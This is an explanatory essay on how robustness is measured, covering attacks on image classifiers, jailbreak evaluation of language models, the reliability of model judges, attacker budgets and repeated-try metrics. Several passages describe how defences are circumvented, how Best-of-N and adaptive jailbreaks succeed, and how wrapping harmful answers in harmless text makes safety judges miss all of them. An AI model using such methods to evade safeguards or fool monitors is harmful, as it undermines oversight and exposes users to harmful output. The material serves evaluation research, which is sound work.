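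The size of the original pool allows a rough estimate of the failure rate, but only for that pool. The ResNet-50 filter kept 8,925 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist, or 11% of them. Some of those 8,925 may have had wrong labels or no clearly visible dragonfly, and the filter also threw out pictures that the classifiers got wrong in some crops but not in others. People who upload to iNaturalist may also photograph dragonflies differently from a system's users. To learn how often a dragonfly classifier fails in a national park's app, someone would have to draw a random sample of the pictures that visitors send in and check the labels by hand.

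## How hard the test attacks the system

When a test attacks each system separately, the score depends on the quality of the attack as well as on how robust the system is. A classifier can score 80% under attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

A threat model specifies what an attacker may know, what they may change and what resources they may use. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) divides it in nearly the same way, into knowledge, constraints and computational effort. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). In a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Researchers usually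 prefer white-box tests because they allow the strongest attacks. White-box tests also follow a principle from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, since secrets leak.

For image classifiers, the most common constraint is that no colour value in the picture may change by more than a small amount ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255 that computers use for colour. The change is small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change:

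$$A_{\text{rob}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the classifier *f* gives picture $x_i$ its correct label $y_i$ after the change δ, and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. Because the formula takes the minimum, one harmful change is enough to count the picture as a failure.

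Nobody can test every possible change to a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Even if each value could change only by a whole number from −8 to +8, there would be up to $17^{3072}$ versions of one picture, a number with about 3,780 digits.

Testers therefore search for harmful changes, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method calculates how a small change to each colour value would affect the classifier's error (the gradient). It moves every value one step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any value past the limit, and repeats this many times.

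### What a failed attack proves

If PGD finds a change that makes the classifier mislabel a picture, the classifier isn't robust on that picture. But when PGD finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer on a given picture. If the proof fails, the classifier may still be robust there, because the method of proof may be too crude to show it. Together, the two bounds give

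$$A_{\text{certified}}\ \le\ A_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ A_{\text{attack}}$$

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 pictures. It is certified correct on 600, meaning no allowed change to those pictures can make it wrong, and it stays correct on 750 under an attack. Its robust accuracy is then between 60% and 75%, because 150 pictures have neither a certificate nor a known failure. If a stronger attack makes it fail on 50 of those, the upper bound drops to 70%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

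A second classifier might have a certificate on 68% of the pictures and score 72% under attack, which puts its robust accuracy between 68% and 72%. The first classifier's robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%, so either could be the more robust, even though a ranking by accuracy under attack would put the first ahead.

The two bounds are sometimes very close. One small network on the public leaderboard RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Getting the bounds this close greatly reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, to 44.73%. For most models the gap is much wider. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, leaves certificates out of the ranking because they often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for models that weren't trained for certification.

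A certificate also covers only its own threat model. For example, a proof about changes of up to 8 steps per colour value doesn't guarantee robustness if someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

### Hidden gradients

A defence can make PGD fail without making the classifier more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the classifier. A very small change in a colour value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction for changing the picture. But changing the values by up to 8 can move many of them across a rounding boundary and change the classifier's label.

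Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on hidden gradients (the "obfuscated gradients" of the title). The makers of all nine had claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Some of the seven used steps like rounding that have no useful gradient, some added randomness that made the gradient unreliable, and some ran so many calculations in a row that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

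The researchers fully circumvented six of the seven defences and partially circumvented the other, while staying within the threat model that each defence's makers had chosen. Under attack, accuracy fell to 9% or less for the six defences on their own, and to 55% for the seventh. When a defence included a step like rounding, the attack ran the whole defence as usual but calculated the gradient as if that step left the picture unchanged. When a defence used randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws.

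The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to label the altered pictures correctly. The better known one kept 47% accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists a model from the same defence paper at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered the estimate by only about three points. That small drop is better evidence of robustness than a high score from a single test.

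Athalye and colleagues also list results that suggest an attack isn't working properly.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step finds more failures than many small ones | A search with many steps should do at least as well |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does, and more |
| Random changes succeed where PGD fails | PGD should find failures that are common enough to hit by chance |
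| A larger limit on changes gives no more failures | Every change that the smaller limit allowed is still available |
| Some pictures survive an attack with no limit | The attacker could replace a cat with a dog |

A reader can apply these checks to published results without knowing how the defence works, but results that pass them may still come from a weak attack.

### Adaptive attacks

The remedy was adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with such a test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen newer defences from leading conferences, most already tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas,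 so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed.

The original testers had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Others had set the search to maximise the wrong quantity. PGD searches for an image that increases a score, and if a high score doesn't reliably mean a wrong label, even a perfect search can end on an image that the classifier still labels correctly. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers.

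Makers of defences have a conflict of interest when they test their own work, since a stronger attack makes their result look worse. But Tramèr and colleagues describe the problem as one of method, and a weak test may also be an honest mistake, because someone who has spent months on a defence may have trouble imagining how it fails. The makers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the new attack worked, and the makers of the other didn't reply.

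Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. That is a problem for benchmarks, which need a procedure that anyone can run on hundreds of models with comparable results.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated as much of the testing as they could. They found that PGD often failed because testers had to choose its step size by hand and because it usually tries to increase cross-entropy, an error measure that contributed to the failures.

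An attack that uses cross-entropy can fail just because a classifier's scores are large. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a picture a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", which makes the probability of "cat" 88%. Multiplying all its scores by 100 doesn't change the label of any picture, but the scores for this one become 500 and 300, the computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1, and the gradient vanishes. PGD then finds few failures, so the multiplication makes the classifier look robust.

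Croce and Hein's alternative measure divides one difference between scores by another:

$$\text{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the result is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5.

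Their procedure, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that survived the previous ones:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy
2. the same method with a form of the new measure that aims at particular wrong labels
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label
4. Square Attack, a black-box search that tries random changes and needs no gradient

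AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly labelled only if the model still labels it correctly under each of four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. A version that uses slightly more computation gave lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

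RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard test for its leaderboard. It fixes the threat model for each ranking, reruns the evaluation independently of the model's makers, and excludes defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably. A model must have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These rules make the scores more trustworthy, but an excluded defence may still be good.

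The benchmark also shows a warning, based on one of Athalye and colleagues' signs, if the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The warning was prompted by a network in which each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the picture make the gradient change abruptly. Its makers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

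### What a fixed set of attacks misses

When a benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, developers can tune their defenses to it, even unintentionally. Researchers who try many ideas and keep the ones that raise the AutoAttack score will sometimes keep one that stops AutoAttack but not other attacks. RobustBench therefore treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, invites outsiders to submit better attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved for each model.

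Its records include four models that each add one of two components to an existing robust network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, and a neural ODE passes the features through a differential equation. The table compares the original network's lowest known accuracy with the modified network's accuracy.

| Dataset | Component added | Original network | Modified network, AutoAttack | Modified network, lowest known |
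|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, all four components seemed to improve robustness, by 1 to almost 5 points. Adaptive attacks eliminated all of these gains. For MeanSparse, testers used the technique that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018 for steps without a useful gradient. RobustBench's automatic check didn't flag any of the three MeanSparse models, so a model can pass the check and still have an inflated score.

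All the figures are upper bounds, and the modified networks may have faced stronger attacks than the originals, so the components didn't necessarily make the networks less robust.

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, judged by each model's lowest known accuracy under attack, scored 93.68% on ordinary pictures and 73.71% under attack. A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack. The top score under attack was 66.56% in 2021, and the newest entries were from 2024, so progress has been slow for such a simple test. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench leader scores 75.22% on ordinary pictures and 42.66% under attack.

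The leaderboard ranks finished models, so it is a poor guide to training methods. Pan and Yao (2026) point out in *FastAT Benchmark* that its entries differ in network design, training length and amount of extra data. The CIFAR-10 leader, for example, trained on 300 million synthetic images. Pan and Yao instead trained the same network three times with each of more than twenty methods, under the same conditions.

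Their results also show that a weaker attack can reverse a comparison. Under ten steps of PGD, a method called ELLE scored higher on average than standard adversarial training (50.7% versus 48.4%), but under AutoAttack it scored lower (32.5% versus 44.3%). ELLE's three runs had a standard deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures, so a single bad run that went undetected under PGD may explain the reversal.

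### The same attack in different software

Testers usually download an attack rather than write their own, and the downloaded code may be faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that tests attacks instead of models. It ran 102 attacks on nine networks and allowed each attack the same number of calculations. For each network, it recorded the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each size of change to the input. It then scored each attack by how close it came to those results, with 100% for matching them at every size.

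The self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Small differences between implementations, such as the number of restarts or the choice of error measure, often cause such gaps. Someone who used the weaker implementation would have overestimated a model's robustness, even though they named a respected attack in their paper. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions.

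The AttackBench score is relative to the best attack tested, so even 100% doesn't mean an attack finds every failure. Evaluators can check their attack software by first running it on a public model that many people have already attacked. If the model's accuracy under attack is much higher than RobustBench lists, the software or its settings are probably at fault.

### Accuracy lost for robustness

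Papers on robust models rarely report how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with models trained without attacks. The table gives averages for each ranking. "Total change" means the limit applies to the whole picture instead of to each colour value.

| Ranking | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Points behind the best ordinary model | Points behind a similar network |
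|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, each value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, each value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model is useful to a buyer who wants to know what else is available. It overstates the loss from adversarial training itself, since the best ordinary models may also have better designs or more training data. The last column gives a closer estimate of that loss, but about half of its comparisons use a related network because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

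Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share *q* of pictures come from a capable attacker. The leading CIFAR-10 model is then right on 93.68% of the ordinary pictures and 73.71% of the attacked ones. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison is right on 99.5% of ordinary pictures and, if it is like other undefended models, on none of the attacked ones. The two are level when

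$$99.5\,(1-q)=93.68\,(1-q)+73.71\,q$$

which gives *q* = 7.3%. If fewer pictures than that come from attackers, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. The robust model could still be the better choice if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error.

### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers have studied small pixel changes for a decade and still find inflated robustness results. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning argue that language models make this problem worse. Both papers mostly discuss tests of whether an attacker can make a model produce harmful content or, when the model controls software tools, take unauthorised actions.

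The first difficulty is the lack of an agreed limit on what an attacker may change. For image classifiers, the limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same, because a classifier should change its answer if someone replaces a cat with a dog. But a model that should never give dangerous instructions should withhold them whatever the input, so there is no obvious place to set a limit. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that some threat models now let the attacker retrain or edit the model itself. Two tests of "robustness to attack" can therefore allow very different attacks.

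Searching for failures is also harder in text than in images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a colour value can, so gradients are a much less reliable guide. Human experts still find failures that automated searches miss, so a result depends on who took part and how long they worked. Automated searches also take a lot of computation. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that one common method runs the model 256,000 times for each test request.

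Some safeguards from image research don't carry over to language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so failure no longer shows that the test is faulty. Certificates are also far from practical for models this large, so testers have an upper bound on robustness but no lower bound.

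A wrong label is easy to recognise, but people can disagree about whether a long answer is harmful, and the models that usually grade such answers make mistakes.

Beyer and colleagues show how much these results can vary for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. They ran the same attack on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with small differences in how the software formatted the conversation, filtered the attack's output and rounded the model's weights. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time in reasonable set-ups that included the model's standing instructions, and 47% of the time without those instructions.

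Most public test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Many defences differ by less than the width of that interval. Small tests can still refute a strong claim, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. If a defence's makers report almost no successful attacks and a new attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests, the interval runs from 78% to 97%, which is enough to reject the original figure.

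The model's settings also matter. Testers often set a model to pick the most likely next word every time, but in real products the model usually picks at random among likely words. So a model that refuses in the test may sometimes comply in a real product.

Many developers reuse old attack prompts to avoid running a new search, although fixed adversarial tests can partly measure general ability. Others run a standard automated attack without adapting it. A defence trained against such an attack may do well only because the test resembles its training. Beyer and colleagues describe a defence that withstood attacks with the same objective as the one used in its training but remained vulnerable to an attack with a different objective. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.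 Their adaptive attacks exceeded 90% success against most of the 12.

Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to measure scientific progress should work on narrower, well-defined problems, as image researchers did by limiting changes to pixels. Schwinn and colleagues propose something similar, including separate tests for different kinds of harm. Real attackers won't keep to artificial limits. Rando and colleagues accept this objection for studies of real security, where showing that an attack works can be valuable even if nobody can define harm exactly. But they argue that a field that can't solve the narrow problems is unlikely to solve the broader ones.

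### Attackers with limited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. They want to learn whether a defence works at all, and they argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in the way that good encryption does. This standard is sensible for a system that well-funded attackers will target, or one where a single failure could be disastrous.

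It may be the wrong standard for other uses. Few people would spend $10,000 to get one advertisement past a small forum's spam filter. Schwinn and colleagues include computational effort in their threat model partly because limiting it makes a test more realistic.

Suppose each try costs an attacker $0.10, and a defence lowers the chance of success per try from 20% to 0.1%. If tries are independent, the average cost of a success rises from $0.50 to $100. That would deter an attacker who expects to gain $20, but not one who expects to gain $10,000. If the provider also closes an account after 50 failed tries, an attacker with one account has only about a 5% chance of succeeding. This defence would count as broken under an adaptive test with unlimited tries, even though it would stop most of the attackers the provider faces.

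This argument is weaker if attackers can share successful attacks. An attack that cost $100 to find and works against 1,000 targets costs $0.10 per target. Rando and colleagues also warn against treating fewer failures in typical cases as progress against the worst case. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but most can still produce harmful output under attack. Successful attacks, even if rare, become more serious as models become more capable.

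A robustness claim that depends on a limited budget can still be sound, provided that it states the budget. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate, and mention several ways to measure effort, including queries, computing time and money. Besides specifying the system, with its settings and any filters, as every robustness claim should, a complete claim would give:

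- what the attacker knew about the system and could change
- the number of tries per target, and whether one success among them counted
- the total queries, computing time and money, and the hours that people spent
- whether anyone designed the attack for this particular defence
- how the testers decided that an attack had succeeded

For example, a company could report that two specialists who knew the design of version 3 of its assistant attacked it for 40 hours with 10,000 queries, with all filters on, and succeeded on 4 of 200 harmful tasks. The 95% confidence interval for that 2% success rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Because the company reports the hours spent, readers can see that the claim doesn't cover a team with 400 hours.

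Results at several budgets are more useful than a result at one. Suppose attacks on system A succeed on 2% of tasks with 100 queries per task and on 60% with 10,000, while attacks on system B succeed on 5% and 10%. System A is the better choice if the provider can hold every attacker to 100 queries. If the provider publishes the model's weights, attackers can query it without limit on their own computers, and only the results for the larger budget are relevant.

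## How answers are graded and combined

An attack success rate depends on who or what decides whether an attack succeeded. One experiment can produce tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so testers usually have another model, called a judge, grade them. They then combine the grades into one score. Both steps can change how robust a system appears.

Grading also requires a definition of a successful attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 requests written to break AI companies' usage rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even a judge that always recognised compliance would count some useful answers as successful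 attacks.

Partial compliance is another borderline case. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counted answers as successes if people had rated them "partially successful". A stricter rule would have given lower success rates.

### Judges on answers produced by attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges grade the answers that attacks produce. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The raters were assessing whether the model had complied, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

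The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges. Their main comparison used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judge released with HarmBench was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Across all 100 requests, the judges' average accuracy was 57%, although a figure caption gives 53%.

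Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful wouldn't have solved the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the judge JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. Combining judges didn't solve it either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

These results cover only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. The researchers didn't pay people to label the rest, since most attempts end in refusals or irrelevant text, so the results leave out the answers that are easiest to grade. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. A judge that is right on 57 of those 100 and on 98% of the other 900 is right on about 94% overall. A judge can therefore be near chance on flagged answers and still have the high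 accuracy that makers of judges report. But the flagged answers count as successful attacks, so mistakes on them directly affect the success rate.

Most of the flagged answers were harmless. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. A harmless majority also fits the paper's remark that fewer answers received each higher rating. So StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of these answers, though the figure could be quite different for another mix of attacks and models.

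The researchers also offer a smaller set of 41 requests, on which the judges' average accuracy rises to 70%. Some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the requests on which the judges had done best and measured the gain on the same labels. The smaller set also leaves out harms that are hard to grade, though a real attacker could still pursue them.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found much better agreement in a sample that included both flagged and unflagged answers. Its three combined evaluators agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 answers. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, including a third of the harmful answers about biology. Agreement may have been higher than in the coin-flip result because the judges were better, the answers were easier, or both. People also rechecked the answers on which the evaluators and human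 labels disagreed, which can raise measured agreement because shared mistakes remain hidden.

### Correcting for false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates with the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{reported rate}\times\text{precision}$$

Suppose a judge reports that attack A succeeded on 80 of 100 requests and attack B on 60, with one answer per request. People read the flagged answers and find that 36 of A's and 54 of B's are harmful. The judge's precision is therefore 45% for A and 90% for B. The corrected success rates are 36% and 54%, so B is the stronger attack. The study found this kind of reversal in one comparison, where an attack called Best-of-N (BoN) had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

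BoN makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. It counts as a success if the judge flags even one answer as harmful, so more attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a run of 1,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one false success. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer has a 30% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five is harmful.

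The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed. Doing so requires the judge's recall, the share of harmful answers that it catches:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If the judge caught 75% of attack A's successes, A's true success rate would be 36% ÷ 0.75, or 48%. Researchers can't estimate the judge's recall, the share of successes it catches, from a sample of only flagged answers, because that sample leaves out the successes the judge missed.

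Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, its precision is 90% when half of the answers are harmful, but 32% when 5% are. Testers therefore can't measure precision on one attack and use it to correct the results of another.

### False alarms and missed harm

A false alarm makes a system look less robust to attack than it is, while a missed harmful answer makes it look more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues combine the two errors in one formula. If an attack truly succeeds at rate α, and the judge catches a share *t* of the successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, then on average it reports

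$$r = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

The next table applies this to the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, where *t* is 76.4% and *f* is 2.3%.

| True success rate | Successes the judge catches | False alarms | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 1.2% | 39.4% |

The same judge can make the measured success rate three times the true rate for attacks on a very robust system and about a fifth too low for attacks on a weak one. The two errors cancel out when the true rate is about 9%.

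A judge's error rates can change with the style of an answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The HarmBench judge missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. That is only 12 more misses among 50 harmful answers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two other judges also missed more harmful answers in story form, by 10 and 20 percentage points. The fourth judge, LLaMA Guard, missed slightly fewer in story form but raised more false alarms. All four judges were slightly more accurate when the answers were rewritten as bullet points.

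Deliberate attempts to fool the judges caused more errors. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed all 50 harmful ones. So a model could get a good robustness score because its harmful instructions happen to be mixed with a lot of harmless text.

Differences in style also make comparisons between systems unreliable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge grades 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it combines the two kinds of error. They also cite a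 real case in which judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

If *t* and *f* are known, testers can solve the formula for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

With the rates from the table, a reported 17.1% becomes (17.1 − 2.3) ÷ 74.1, or 20%. The correction is unstable when the judge is poor. If *t* is 55% and *f* is 50%, the denominator is only 0.05, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

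*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers measure *t* and *f* on one model's answers and use them for another's. Judges graded two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, one judge's *t* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models reversed their order, and the mistake could not be seen from the confidence interval. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could be worse than no correction. People therefore need to label a sample of answers from each system being compared, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

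### Success on every try

A system that gives the right answer once may not do so again. For a task that people will repeat, testers can measure the probability that the system succeeds on every one of *k* tries, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) and other agent benchmarks write as pass^*k*. For *n* tasks, where the system succeeds on task *i* with probability $p_i$ and the tries at each task are independent, the average is

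$$\text{pass}^{k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\,k}$$

If a system has a 97% chance of succeeding on any task and its tries are independent, it has a $0.97^5$, or about 86%, chance of succeeding on all five tries at a task. But if it always succeeds on 97% of tasks and always fails on the other 3%, it succeeds on all five tries for 97% of tasks. The single-try score is 97% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

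| Pattern of success | One try | All five tries | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% chance on every task | 97% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 94% of tasks always succeed, 6% succeed half the time | 97% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 97% of tasks always succeed, 3% always fail | 97% | 97% | 97% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests comparing the measured result with the one expected if the tries were independent. A large gap means that something the tries share, such as the task's difficulty or the prompt's wording, affects whether they succeed.

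The gap is very large in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single tries. If all tasks were equally hard and tries were independent, it would succeed on all 20 tries about 0.002% of the time. Its estimated rate was 46.89%, so it must solve many tasks almost every time and others rarely or never. Astra ranked fifth on single tries but second on all 20. Kimi-K3 solved the highest share of tasks at least once, 93.89%, but its estimated rate for all 20 tries was only 17.60%. It could be useful where someone can check the results and rerun failed tasks, but it would be a poor choice for unattended work.

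The method for estimating how often an agent succeeds on every try also affects the score. This benchmark uses a plug-in estimate, which normally means raising each task's observed success rate to the power of 20. A task solved 19 times out of 20 then counts as 0.36 of a success, even though the agent failed once. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was 11.75%, but it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, on all 20 tries.

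An attacker usually needs only one success, so tests of attacks often report the share of requests on which at least one of *k* tries worked. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared two attacks this way but gave one of them many more tries. That attack produced 392 answers per request, from which a model picked the most promising for grading, and it scored 89%. The other produced one answer per request and scored 31%. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported a similar figure, 88%, for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, though with a different judge.

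### Consistency on easy questions

Humanity's First Exam counts a family of four similar questions as solved only if a model answers each one correctly four times. To estimate how often this happens, Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question from every model. If *c* of the six are right, they estimate the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right as

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

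For example, if five of the six answers are right, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain only right answers, so the question scores 33%. A family's score is the product of its four scores, and the final measure is the average over all families. The five best models scored 86% on this measure. The next table compares some of the 18 models with what independent tries would produce.

| Model | One try | All four tries at a question | All four, if tries were independent | All 16 tries in a family |
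|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 31.3% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely drops when it must answer the same question correctly four times, so nearly all its failures are on questions it always gets wrong. Its score falls from 97.5% to 92.4% when questions are graded in families of four, because one failed question fails the whole family. If the four questions were unrelated, the score would be about 90.4%, close to the actual result.

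Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any wrong answers had them on only one question. This suggests the failures depend more on the particular question than on a missing skill. A model that couldn't count objects, for instance, should fail all four questions in a counting family. Small changes to a question seem to matter, although some versions may be harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few mistakes. The researchers had checked that this variant had a clear answer, but they tested people only on the original questions.

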